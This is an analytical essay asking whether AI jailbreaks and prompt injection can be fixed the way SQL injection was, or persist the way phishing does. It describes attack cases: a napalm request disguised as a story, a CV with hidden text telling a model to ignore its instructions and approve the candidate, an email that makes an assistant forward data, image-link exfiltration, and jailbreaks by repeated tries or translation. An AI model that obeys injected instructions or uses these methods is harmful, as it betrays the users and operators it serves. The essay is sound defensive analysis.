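# Are AI jailbreaks a fixable bug class, like SQL injection, or a permanent risk, like phishing?

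## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and what it would mean to solve them

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets an AI language model to do something its safeguards should prevent, such as giving instructions for making a weapon or writing code to break into a computer system. Developers block the techniques they learn of, and users find new ones. People in computer security disagree about whether this can ever stop, and they tend to compare jailbreaks with two older attacks, SQL injection and phishing. In SQL injection, text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Parameterised queries are a complete technical fix because they keep the typed text separate from the command. Phishing, in which a message tricks someone into handing over a password or a payment, has no such fix, and organisations have lived with it for decades.

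Developers may eventually be able to design jailbreaks away if they are like SQL injection, but will have to manage them indefinitely if they are like phishing. Much of the evidence, however, concerns prompt injection, a related attack that exploits some of the same weaknesses but has a different attacker and victim. Both attacks depend on how a language model takes in text.

### One sequence of tokens

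A language model predicts how a text continues. It handles text as tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. *Insights into User Interface Innovations from a Design Thinking Workshop at deRSE25* (2025) gives the example of "unbelievable", which a model might receive as "un", "believe" and "able". The model produces one token, the surrounding software adds it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. The model keeps no memory between exchanges, so for every reply the application sends it the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the whole conversation so far and the user's latest message.

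If the application has also fetched a web page or an email, that text goes into the model's input too. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the result as a single continuous stream. Developers divide the stream with role tags, which label each part as the system prompt, the user's message or the output of a tool. The tags also set priority, so the system prompt outranks the user's message, and the model should use a tool's output as information without following any instructions in it.

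The tags separate text less strictly than they seem to. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026), a study of how models represent text, prints the template it used for Alibaba's Qwen3 model. The document and the instruction about it sit together between the markers that open and close the user's turn. In *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* (2023), the programmer Simon Willison explained that a model receives a list of integers, one per token, and that any marks a developer puts around untrusted text become part of the same list. A database engine that receives a parameterised query cannot run the typed text as a command, whereas a language model has only its training to keep text and commands apart. It has learned from many examples that text under one tag outranks text under another, and it usually behaves accordingly.

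### What the safeguards do

Refusal training changes the model itself. After the model has learned from a large body of general text, developers train it further on dangerous requests where the right response is to decline. A safety classifier is a separate, usually smaller model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it scores as harmful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes using both to safeguard one of the company's most capable models, along with later analysis of usage for patterns of misuse.

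Classifiers block some harmless requests and allow some harmful ones, and a developer can choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a request has to look clearly safe to get through. The company calls this over-blocking a safety margin, and grades jailbreaks by how far past it they get. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier would have withheld only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one or a few dangerous behaviours, and a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unblocks a wide range of them. The number of known jailbreaks is therefore a poor measure of danger. One universal jailbreak might be worse than a hundred narrow ones, because an attacker who has it doesn't need to keep searching for others.

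### Who attacks whom

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to make napalm, and the model declines. The user then puts the same request in a sentimental story, and the model answers. This is a jailbreak. The user has bypassed the developer's policy through the input channel the developer provided, just by rewording the request.

In prompt injection, a third party attacks the user or the developer through something the model reads on their behalf. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate has hidden text in the CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. If the model complies, the recruiter is the victim and may never see why the candidate was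 approved. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likewise defines the attacker as someone who is neither the user nor the AI. Microsoft makes the same distinction under different names, and Ho's *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks* calls a jailbreak a "direct" prompt attack and an injection an "indirect" one.

Willison (2022) coined the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, the day after Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, when given a sentence to translate, would follow an order contained in the sentence. Willison took the name from SQL injection, because in both cases a program joins trusted instructions and untrusted text into one string. In the same post, Willison hoped that model providers would offer something like parameterised queries, with the instruction in one slot and the data in another. In April 2023 Willison added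 that this looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the then-current architecture.

By then many people were also using "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaks. Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, tried to separate the two with a test that says an attack is not prompt injection if nobody has joined trusted and untrusted strings. This test usually gives the same result as asking who attacks whom, but not always. In a public translation service, the user types the hostile sentence, so Goodside's trick counts as injection on Willison's test even though no third party is involved. The two categories also overlap when a developer writes safety rules into the system prompt and a user overrides them by imitating a system message. Ye and colleagues count that kind of jailbreak as prompt injection but exclude other jailbreaks.

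To judge whether an attack can be fixed, it is more useful to ask who the attacker is, because that determines what information a defence can use. Willison's 2024 post compares the napalm story with a prompt that tells an email assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address. A filter trained on jailbreaks will let the email request through, because it would be an ordinary request from the account's owner and is an attack only because a stranger put it in an email. The napalm request comes from the person entitled to give the model instructions, and only its content is objectionable. A system that reliably tracked where each piece of text came from could in principle refuse the stranger's request, but knowing the source would not help it identify the napalm request as harmful.

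Jailbreaks can now have serious consequences. In June 2026 the US government put two Anthropic models under export controls after learning that researchers had bypassed the safeguards on one of them. It was reasonable in 2024, but is no longer, to think as Willison did that prompt injection was much more serious than jailbreaking and that the usual harm from a jailbreak was an embarrassing screenshot.

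### Three meanings of "solved"

In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier wrote in July 2026, "We know that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case," then observed that defenders are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases. The two claims are consistent because people use "solved" to mean at least three different things.

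Calling an attack "solved" can mean that a complete fix exists, one that stops every instance of the attack wherever developers apply it, no matter what the attacker writes. Parameterised queries meet that standard for SQL injection. An attack can be solved in this sense even if nobody uses the fix.

Solving an attack can mean making it rare. David C dates the first descriptions of SQL injection to the 1990s and its peak to around 2010, and reports that it is now rare in websites, after a decade of breaches pushed developers towards better defaults. Finding a remedy is different from getting it widely used. An attack can also become rare without a complete fix, if it stops being worth the attacker's time.

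"Solved" can also mean that attacks continue and some succeed, but the people responsible can tolerate the remaining harm. David C recommends this view of prompt injection and adds that a language model may be the wrong tool wherever the remaining risk is unacceptable. Anthropic takes a similar position on jailbreaks. It considers full robustness "probably impossible" and aims to make serious jailbreaks require substantial resources and to find them before criminals do. The tolerable failure rate depends on what the model can do. A rate that nobody would notice in a translation app could be unacceptable in a model able to help with an attack on a power grid.

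Much of the argument about jailbreaks comes from confusing these meanings of "solved." Willison said in November 2023 that an AI lab should announce a solution and prove that nobody could get around it, which is a demand for a complete fix. A lab that replies with a falling attack rate is addressing whether attacks are rare or their harm is tolerable, and the two sides may agree on all the facts.

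### Defences by rule and defences by odds

Only deterministic defences can provide a complete fix. Microsoft (2025) defines these as defences that guarantee a particular attack will fail even if the model inside the system misbehaves, whereas probabilistic defences make success less likely. For example, a hijacked assistant can include an image in its reply whose web address contains private information, and the user's browser sends that information to the attacker's server when it fetches the image. After an outside researcher reported such a flaw, Microsoft blocked the route with a rule that works however the attack is worded, because it does not examine the wording. The guarantee covers only that route, and the model may still follow hidden instructions in ways the rule does not address. Microsoft regarded deterministic detection of the injections themselves as an open research problem.

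Refusal training, safety classifiers and role tags are all probabilistic, which is a weakness in security. Willison (2022) argued in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that if a protection against SQL injection worked in 99% of cases, someone would eventually find an exploit that got through.

The arithmetic is short. Let each try succeed with probability *p*, independently of the others. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, so at least one succeeds with probability

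1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p*, the chance that a single try succeeds, is 1%, *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that an attacker has about a 60% chance of success within 90 tries. Within 300 tries, the chance is about 95%. An attacker needs roughly 3/*p* tries to reach 95%, so a defence that cuts *p* to 0.1% raises the number needed from about 300 to about 3,000. That improvement could be decisive if tries are slow or costly, but it still differs in kind from a deterministic defence, where *p* is zero and the number of tries doesn't matter.

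Real attacks do not follow the formula exactly, as the table shows by comparing it with measured rates for prompt injection. The 15-try figures are Anthropic's, as quoted by Schneier, and the 200-try figures come from VentureBeat's report on the technical documentation for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Model | Success on one try | Tries allowed | Formula's result | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
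| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

Every measured figure is lower than the formula predicts, most likely because *p* varies from target to target. Suppose half of all targets give way 2% of the time and the other half never do. The average success rate on one try is 1%, but after 300 tries the attacker has broken nearly all of the first half and none of the second, for a total just under 50% instead of the formula's 95%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in jailbreaks of several leading models of the time, tested on 159 harmful requests. The formula held for each request, but the average over requests climbed much more slowly because a few requests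 had tiny success rates and held out for thousands of tries. The exception was Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, which gave way on every request within the allowed number of tries, so no resistant requests were left to slow the average. The setting matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that the attack on Opus 4.6 failed 200 times out of 200 in a constrained coding environment.

The independence assumption can also make an attacker look weaker than they are, because a competent attacker studies each refusal and adjusts the next try. Attackers can also share what they find, so a jailbreak that took one person 300 tries may take everyone who reads about it only one. However, the formula also ignores monitoring by defenders, which can make an attacker look stronger than they are. David C points out that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so defenders can detect them from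 logs of failed attempts before they succeed.

An attacker can get harmful answers just by repeating a request, without learning anything from failed attempts. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, in their original wording and with no jailbreak. With one try per request, the model produced no harmful answers. With 100 tries per request, an automated judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. The model is old and weak, and picking the worst of 100 answers gives the judge 100 chances to err. But the result does show that a model can refuse a request on one try and comply with the same request on another.

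The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. In the same study, attacks that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 144 of 150 cases when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success. A stricter judge, which checked whether the reply was specific and convincing, counted 4. The researchers read 50 of the replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

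## How SQL injection and memory bugs were fixed, and why many remain

An attacker can't get past a correctly parameterised query, however many times they try, because of the order in which the database processes it. A small example shows how this works.

### One query, built two ways

Suppose a bank's website asks for a user name and shows the balance of that account. The program behind the page holds most of a command in SQL, the language in which programs query databases, and pastes the typed name into a gap. When someone types `tom`, the database receives this:

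```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom'
```

The quotation marks show where the name starts and stops. An attacker can type a quotation mark too. OWASP's *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet*, a guide from a non-profit that works on web security, uses the example `tom' or '1'='1`. In the same gap, that input produces a different command:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = 'tom' or '1'='1'
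```

The attacker's first quotation mark ends the name early, and the database reads what follows as SQL. Because '1' always equals '1', the condition is true for every row, and the database returns every customer's balance. The database parsed the command correctly, but the command arrived as a single piece of text, with nothing to mark which characters came from the developer and which from the visitor.

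With a prepared statement, the usual form of a parameterised query, the program sends the command first and leaves a placeholder where the name will go:

```
SELECT account_balance FROM user_data WHERE user_name = ?
```

The *Overview* of PostgreSQL's communication protocol describes what happens next in that widely used open-source database. In the parse step, the database analyses the command and works out which table it concerns, which column to compare and what to return. The command still lacks a value, so it cannot run until the bind step, when the program supplies the value and the database puts it in the slot. The database then executes the command.

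If the attacker now sends the same input, it arrives after the database has parsed the query. The database looks for a customer whose name is the whole 14-character string, including the quotation marks, and finds none. However much SQL an input contains, the database only compares it with the names in the table.

### What a placeholder cannot hold

A placeholder can stand for a piece of data, but not for part of a command's structure. *Basic Statements*, a page of the PostgreSQL database's manual, explains that a developer who wants to choose a table or column while the program is running has to insert its name into the command as text. The database needs the name to parse the command, so the developer can't supply it later. The developer also has to insert ASC or DESC, the keywords for ascending and descending sort order, as text.

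FacturaScripts, an open-source accounting and business-management program, had a flaw at this point. Its programming interface let other software request lists of records in a chosen order, and its code pasted the requested order straight into the query's ORDER BY clause. The CVE Program, which catalogues publicly known vulnerabilities, listed the flaw in February as *FacturaScripts has SQL Injection vulnerability in API ORDER BY Clause* (2026). Anyone with a login to the interface could run their own SQL through the sort setting of any list that supported sorting.

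The developers fixed that flaw, but GitLab's *CVE-2026-45262* (2026) describes a related one that became public in July. The hostile text was in the name of the column to filter by, while the value, which developers usually worry about, was harmless. The code cleaned column names before using them but exempted names of a certain form. A tester with only a read-only key to the customer list used the exemption to extract the administrator's password hash and login cookie, and then opened the administrator's pages. The advisory rated the flaw 9.9 out of 10 and still listed no patch in August.

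Developers have a different but also complete remedy here. OWASP recommends that the program keep its own list of permitted names and use the visitor's input only to pick from the list. For a sort direction, the program can convert the input to true or false and then write ASC or DESC itself. Either way, the visitor's text never enters the command. The list works because the developer knows every column in the table and can write them all down.

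Separating commands from data would not work for a reporting tool whose users write their own SQL, because their text is the command. The operator can only restrict what their accounts may read or change. Prepared statements have a related limit in ordinary applications. If a visitor to the bank's website types another customer's name, the name is valid input and the database returns that customer's balance. The application has to check who is logged in to decide whether the visitor may see it. OWASP warns about attacks of this kind, in which someone replaces a permitted value with one they have no right to use, and advises giving each database account access only to what it needs.

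### A remedy as old as the attack

Developers have had a fix for SQL injection for as long as the public has known about the attack. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, an article for the hacker magazine Phrack, the pseudonymous rain.forest.puppy (1998) showed how text from a web form could carry extra commands into Microsoft's database server. A colleague had already told Microsoft, which, according to the article, replied that this was not a problem. The article's top-ranked suggestion was to keep the SQL in the database as a stored procedure and pass the visitor's input to it as parameters.

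The article also shows why cleaning the input, a more obvious defence, works badly. One of Microsoft's web tools doubled every quotation mark that a visitor typed, so that the database would treat the pair as an ordinary character inside the text. This protected names, but SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers, so an attacker could add a command after a phone number without typing any. A developer who relies on cleaning has to know which characters matter in every position of every query, and one oversight is enough to allow an attack. OWASP now strongly discourages it as a main defence. Changing the delimiter doesn't help much either because, according to the PostgreSQL manual, a value can contain whichever delimiter the developer picks. Willison objects to putting delimiters around untrusted text in a prompt for a similar reason.

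On the eleventh anniversary of the Phrack article, Tom Cross, a manager at IBM's security research group, told eWeek (2009) that criminals had worked out how to use SQL injection broadly only in the previous year or year and a half. For most of its first decade, then, the attack did too little damage to force developers to change their habits, and by the time it did, a great many websites were vulnerable.

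SQL injection continued to cause breaches after the fix was available. According to the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023), a ransomware gang called CL0P began exploiting a previously unknown SQL injection flaw in MOVEit Transfer, a product organisations use to send each other files, on 27 May 2023. The gang used the flaw to install a web shell, a small program that lets an intruder control a server remotely. The attacks affected thousands of organisations. CISA and the FBI later complained in a *Secure by Design Alert* that manufacturers were still shipping products with this type of flaw, even though it had been widely known, and effective defences had been available, for two decades.

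### Rare in websites, second in the rankings

SQL injection ranked second in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), up from third the year before. MITRE is a US non-profit that catalogues the root causes of vulnerabilities. Only cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text runs as code in other visitors' browsers, ranked higher.

MITRE's ranking is consistent with David C's remark that SQL injection is now rarely seen in websites, because the ranking does not measure what fraction of websites are vulnerable. MITRE explains that it combines the number of published vulnerability records that share a root cause with the average severity of those records. A record usually describes a flaw in a product that many organisations install, such as MOVEit or FacturaScripts. A company that finds a hole in its own website can normally close it without anyone publishing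 a record. The count therefore rises when a flaw in such a product is published, however many websites are secure.

The count also grows when people report more vulnerabilities of every kind. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) puts the year's total at 39,080 records. SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 from the previous year, and cross-site scripting records by more than 3,000. MITRE attributes such rises partly to the overall growth in records. It also changed how it assigns records to weaknesses, which makes small changes in rank hard to interpret.

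SQL injection is serious and common among reported flaws, but it accounts for relatively few of the flaws that attackers are known to have used recently. For each weakness, MITRE lists how many of its records appear in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. SQL injection had 4, while a different injection flaw, in which input runs as a command on the operating system, had 20, and a memory bug known as use-after-free had 14. David C's claim that SQL injection is rare in websites rests on professional experience, without figures, but it is consistent with these numbers. The MOVEit attack needed only one SQL injection flaw, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean little harm.

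Known remedies often go unused. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026) reports CISA's finding that 41.5% of the entries in its exploited-vulnerabilities catalogue come from "stubborn weaknesses", types of flaw that have been in MITRE's top 25 nearly every year since 2019. CISA blames the culture of software companies. That is plausible for SQL injection, where the safe method is no harder than the unsafe one, but less fair for memory bugs, where the remedy can mean replacing a programming language.

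### Memory bugs and the cost of old code

Programs in C and C++ can read and write memory by address, and the languages generally don't check that an address belongs to the intended object. If a program reserves 64 bytes for an input and copies in 100, the last 36 overwrite whatever is stored next to the reserved space. An attacker who chooses those bytes carefully can change which instructions the program runs next. In a use-after-free bug, the program keeps using memory after releasing it, when something else may already be stored there. As with SQL injection, input data ends up controlling what the machine does.

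Rust, a newer language for the same kind of low-level work, prevents most memory bugs. Its compiler rejects any program in which a reference might outlive the memory it points to, and the compiled program checks that an array index is within bounds before using it. Programmers can still make these mistakes, but they get an error message or a crash, while the same mistake in C might let an attacker in.

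Google began writing new parts of Android in Rust several years ago, without trying to rewrite the old ones. By Google's count, memory bugs made up 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019, 35% in 2022 and 24% in 2024. Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*, reports that the share fell below 20% for the first time in 2025. The number of memory bugs also dropped, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so the share's fall over those years wasn't just the result of other bugs multiplying.

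Google has found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. Its historical figure for C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million. Vander Stoep describes the difference as more than a thousandfold.

A rate based on one bug is uncertain. If such bugs turn up at random, finding one is consistent, at the usual 95% level, with an average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines. Even at that rate, the gap would be roughly 900-fold. The comparison may also be biased, because people have had longer to find bugs in the C and C++ code and Google is judging its own decision, but the bias would have to be enormous to explain a difference this large.

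The single Rust bug was in a block of code marked `unsafe`, where the programmer takes responsibility for some of the checks that Rust normally makes. Operating systems use such blocks to communicate with hardware and with older code in C, and about 4% of Android's Rust is in them. The bug, in image-decoding software, allowed a write past the end of a buffer. Google caught it before any public release. Attackers could not have exploited it on phones with Android's default memory allocator, because the allocator surrounds large memory allocations with inaccessible pages and the overflow would have crashed the program.

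Google has found one memory vulnerability in its unsafe Rust, which makes up 4 per cent of its 5 million lines of Rust, or 200,000 lines. At C's historical rate, that much code would contain about 200 vulnerabilities. This is evidence against critics' suggestion that unsafe Rust might be as dangerous as C, or worse. Vander Stoep isn't certain why unsafe blocks have so few vulnerabilities, but suggests that most of Rust's checks still apply inside them, that programmers keep them small enough to reason about, and that reviewers examine them more closely.

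Old code is the larger remaining problem. Companies still use a vast amount of C and C++, and Help Net Security notes that replacing it can take years and a great deal of money. Android's approach avoids most of that expense but requires a long transition. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its model Claude, in a project with its partner Theorem, had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. This kind of work used to take experts years, though each proof covers only the properties it states, such as freedom from memory errors on inputs up to a set size.

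### Moving the controls off the telephone line

Telephone companies had a version of the same problem before web forms existed. For decades, American long-distance exchanges signalled to each other with tones on the same lines that carried callers' voices, and they could not distinguish the company's tones from a caller's. A tone of 2,600 hertz meant that a line was idle. In the 1960s and 1970s, enthusiasts known as phone phreaks found that playing this tone into a handset could make the far exchange release the call while the caller kept hold of the line. They could then use other tones to place a new call anywhere for free.

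AT&T monitored calls for signs of fraud and helped to prosecute offenders, but this didn't fix the weakness. In 1976 it began moving the control signals to a separate data network, and an international standard, Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), followed in 1980. When signalling is separate, the exchange transmits any tone a caller plays as ordinary sound. Like prepared statements, the new system protected only those who installed it, and a rural exchange in Minnesota was still using the old tones in 2006.

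The new channel, SS7, had its own serious flaw. It does not require senders to prove who they are or that they have a right to make a request, because its designers expected only a small group of telephone companies ever to have access. Access later spread to many more companies, some of which resold it. In 2014 the German researchers Tobias Engel and Karsten Nohl showed that someone with access could track a phone's location and intercept its calls and messages. In 2017 thieves used SS7 to intercept the one-time codes that German banks texted to customers, and emptied their accounts.

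None of this lets a caller control an exchange by whistling again. But the separate channel only restricted where commands could come from, and anyone who reached it could give them. The bank's prepared statement has the same limit. It doesn't check whether the user is authorized, so it can return one customer's balance to another.

### The conditions for closing a bug class

A complete fix for SQL injection was possible partly because SQL has a formal grammar. Its rules define exactly what counts as a command and what each part does, so an engineer can test or even prove that a value cannot change the command. Rust's memory rules are similarly exact, and a telephone exchange responded to a short list of tones. English has no comparable rules for which sentences are instructions, which is one reason the same approach may fail for language models.

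The fix also needs a component that enforces the boundary and that the attacker's data cannot influence. That component is the database engine for prepared statements, the compiler and run-time checks for Rust, and the exchange for telephone calls. None of them has to judge whether an input looks suspicious. Defences that relied on that judgement, like AT&T's monitoring or the cleaning of web input, caught some attacks and missed others.

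The fix also requires that data never need to act as an instruction. A customer's name never needs to alter a query, and a caller's voice never needs to operate a telephone exchange, so developers lose nothing by making both impossible. A requested sort order is harder because the user is supposed to influence the command, and developers can handle it safely only because there are few choices. An assistant that reads an email and does what it asks is a much harder case, because the email is supposed to influence the assistant's actions and could make many different requests. Some designs put ordinary software around a language model to restore the separation between data and instructions. Their usefulness depends on how many tasks can be done without letting data direct the assistant's actions.

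Even where all this holds, whether developers use the fix depends largely on the defaults. Many web frameworks now build parameterised queries automatically, so a developer who has never heard of SQL injection is usually safe from it. A Rust programmer has to type `unsafe` to give up a protection, and a reviewer can search for that word. In C, by contrast, the programmer has to remember to add each check.

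Safe defaults spread faster when they save money. At Google, Rust changes spend about 25% less time in review than C++ changes, and developers roll back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Telephone companies had a motive to replace their signalling because they themselves were losing revenue to the phreaks. But a software maker may lose very little when its product leaks its customers' data. CISA has so far relied mainly on voluntary pledges and on asking buyers to demand more secure software.

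## Why phishing persists, and which part of it was stopped

Phishing doesn't require a software flaw. Suppose an accounts clerk receives an email that seems to come from a regular supplier, with new bank details for the next invoice, and pays into that account. The bank receives a valid instruction from someone authorized to give it, and nothing in the instruction distinguishes this payment from the legitimate ones the clerk made that week. The only error is the clerk's false belief, which the bank's software can't check.

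SQL injection depends on a visitor's text ending up where only the developer's commands belong, and parameterised queries prevent that. A phishing email arrives in an inbox, where emails belong, and persuades a reader who has the authority that the attacker lacks. An equivalent fix for phishing would have to stop emails from influencing the people who read them, and nobody would want email that worked that way.

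### How much phishing there is

The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry association, counted 3.8 million phishing websites in 2025, slightly more than the 3.76 million in 2024 (APWG, 2026). APWG's *Phishing Activity Trends Report, 2nd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports 1,069,681 for April to June, 10% more than in the previous quarter. June's total was the highest in more than three years, though well below the total for April 2023. These counts depend on people reporting what they see, and some mail systems now stop users from forwarding phishing emails to APWG because the emails look harmful.

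Phishing's share of successful attacks is harder to pin down. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches from about a year ending in late 2025. Phishing was the way in for 16% of them, the same as the year before. Pretexting, in which an attacker wins someone's trust with an invented story, often over the phone, accounted for another 6%, and software vulnerabilities for 31%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Phishing Dominates as Initial Entry Method for Cyber-Attacks* (2026) reports that Cisco Talos's incident responders traced just over half of their cases from March to June 2026 to phishing, up from a third the quarter before. Verizon's figure is probably the better guide to what is typical, because it pools data from almost a hundred contributors, while the Talos figure covers one company's cases over a few months. But Verizon's data ends earlier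 and would miss a recent rise.

Most phishing does little damage. DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official British survey, found that 38% of businesses reported phishing in the previous 12 months, down from 42% two years earlier. Businesses that had suffered any kind of breach or attack reported a median cost of £0 for their worst one. The losses are concentrated in a small number of cases. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 191,561 complaints of phishing or spoofing in 2025, more than for any other crime. It received 24,768 about business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier to get a payment. IC3 puts the losses from business email compromise at $3 billion, or about $120,000 per complaint.

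### What training achieves

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The organisation randomly divided the staff into five groups and sent out ten different emails over eight monthly rounds in 2023. People in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page. Clickers in the other four groups saw either a page of tips or an interactive exercise, which was either generic or about the email they had just fallen for.

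The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a statistically significant difference. The choice of email mattered much more. A message about a suspended Outlook account fooled 1.8% of its recipients, while one about a change to the vacation policy fooled 30.8%. Training did almost nothing against the vacation email, which fooled 31.0% of the control group and between 29.9% and 32.0% of each trained group. The organisation's compulsory annual security course did no better. Employees who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had taken it many months before.

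One reason is that few staff read the training. More than half of the sessions ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email. They may have been more careful to begin with, but finishing a page of tips brought no such benefit, which is some evidence that the exercise itself helped. Even if the exercise caused the whole difference and every employee finished it, the average click rate would fall only from about 13% to between 10% and 11%.

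An attacker can also keep trying. In the first month 9.7% of the staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for a given email, about 65% would be expected to have clicked by then. The real figure is lower because some people are harder to fool than others, but there was no sign of a large group who were immune. Hundreds of employees avoided the first seven emails and clicked on the eighth. The trial measured clicks, and some of the people who clicked would presumably have stopped before typing in a password.

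Results from other workplaces are similar. Ho and colleagues cite a 15-month study of 14,000 corporate employees, by Lain and colleagues, in which training didn't help and may have made people slightly more likely to click. Lain's group found a small improvement in a smaller trial in 2024, but emails that only warned staff of the consequences of failing worked just as well, so people may have benefited more from the reminder than from the lesson.

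Some training has worked better. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), a paper on simulated phishing, lists a 2017 trial by Jensen and colleagues in which people given mindfulness training were less susceptible to phishing than those given ordinary rule-based training or none. But the researchers sent their test email only ten days after the training, and in several of the studies that Ho and colleagues review, people had lost the knowledge they gained within five months.

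### Filters and the attackers who test them

Mail filters stop far more phishing than training does, but there is so much email that even a very good filter lets a lot through. According to HealthTech's *Out Phishing* (2025), UC San Diego Health receives about 30 million emails a month and its filter blocks half of them. The magazine estimates that even with a success rate of 99.9%, about 15,000 potentially malicious emails could still reach the organisation's 23,000 employees. If staff clicked on only 2% of those, close to the lowest rate in the trial, that would be 300 clicks a month.

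A filter classifies a message by whether it looks deceptive, and attackers can change how it looks. The security firm Fortra, which supplies data to APWG, saw more phishers begin with a harmless business enquiry and send the link only after the victim replied. It also saw fraudsters swap the sender's name with the subject line, presumably to avoid filters that check the sender field for executives' names.

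Attackers can also avoid email. Another contributor to the same report recorded a 40% rise in phishing by text message between the first and second quarters of 2026, and a 20% rise in phishing by phone call. In simulations, Verizon found that lures sent by text, voice and similar channels had a median success rate 40% higher than emailed ones.

### A login with nothing to give away

For years the standard protection against a stolen password was a short, temporary code that the user receives by text message or reads from an app. But a user fooled by a fake site will enter the code as readily as the password. The attacker must then enter both on the real site before the code expires, which software can do in seconds.

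Google's engineers were more pessimistic about users. In *Security Keys* (2016), Lang, Czeskis and colleagues wrote of sites that imitate a bank or email provider, "we assume that most users will fall for this trick." They designed a small device, the security key, to protect people who had already fallen for it.

The device uses pairs of cryptographic keys. The private key in each pair can sign a message, and the public key can check the signature but can't produce one. When a customer registers a device with bank.com, the site sends a random value called a challenge. The browser passes this to the device, along with the address of the site it's connected to. The device creates a new key pair for that address and sends back the public key and a handle, which is a label the site can later use to refer to that pair. The private key stays under the device's control.

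To log the customer in, bank.com sends the handle and a new challenge. The browser again adds the site's address, and the device checks that it created this key pair for that address. If it did, the device waits for the customer to touch it and then signs the challenge. The site checks the signature against the public key it has stored. Every login uses a new challenge, so an old signature can't be used to log in again.

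Now suppose the customer is on bamk.com, a convincing copy. The attacker starts a login at the real bank, receives the handle and the challenge, and forwards both to the customer's browser. The browser adds the address bamk.com, because that is the site it is connected to. The device finds that the handle belongs to a different address and rejects the request. Even if the customer is fooled and touches the device repeatedly, it produces no signature, and there is no code to read aloud or type in. If the attacker asks the customer to register the device with bamk.com, the device creates a new key pair that is not registered with bank.com.

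Engineers call this origin binding, because a site's origin is its address as the browser records it. Passkeys work the same way, but a phone, computer or password manager holds the private key, and the passkey usually replaces the password too. Origin binding meets the conditions that made SQL injection fixable. The rule is exact, because two addresses either match or don't. The browser and the device enforce it, and nothing the attacker writes on a web page can affect the comparison. It also doesn't inconvenience honest users, because no one needs to log in to a bank through somebody else's website.

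### The evidence from Google and Cloudflare

Google's *New research* (2019) reports a year-long study with two universities that compared security keys with older methods. Codes sent by text message stopped 96% of bulk phishing attacks but only 76% of attacks aimed at a particular person. Prompts on the user's phone stopped 99% of bulk attacks and 90% of targeted ones. No users who relied exclusively on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing. However, Google did not say how many such users there were, and people who choose to buy a security key are probably more cautious than average, so this result is weaker evidence for the keys than it seems.

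Google's workforce is a better test because the company made security keys compulsory, so the result doesn't depend on cautious people choosing to use them. Google told KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since the requirement began in early 2017. Google was reporting on its own security, and its claim covers only takeovers that someone reported or confirmed. Still, its staff are an obvious target, and a year and a half is a long time for a group that size to go without a known case.

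The keys were also easier to use. Lang and colleagues found that 3% of logins with one-time codes failed in the period they examined, while none failed with security keys. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. As with Rust, the safer method spread more easily because it also saved work.

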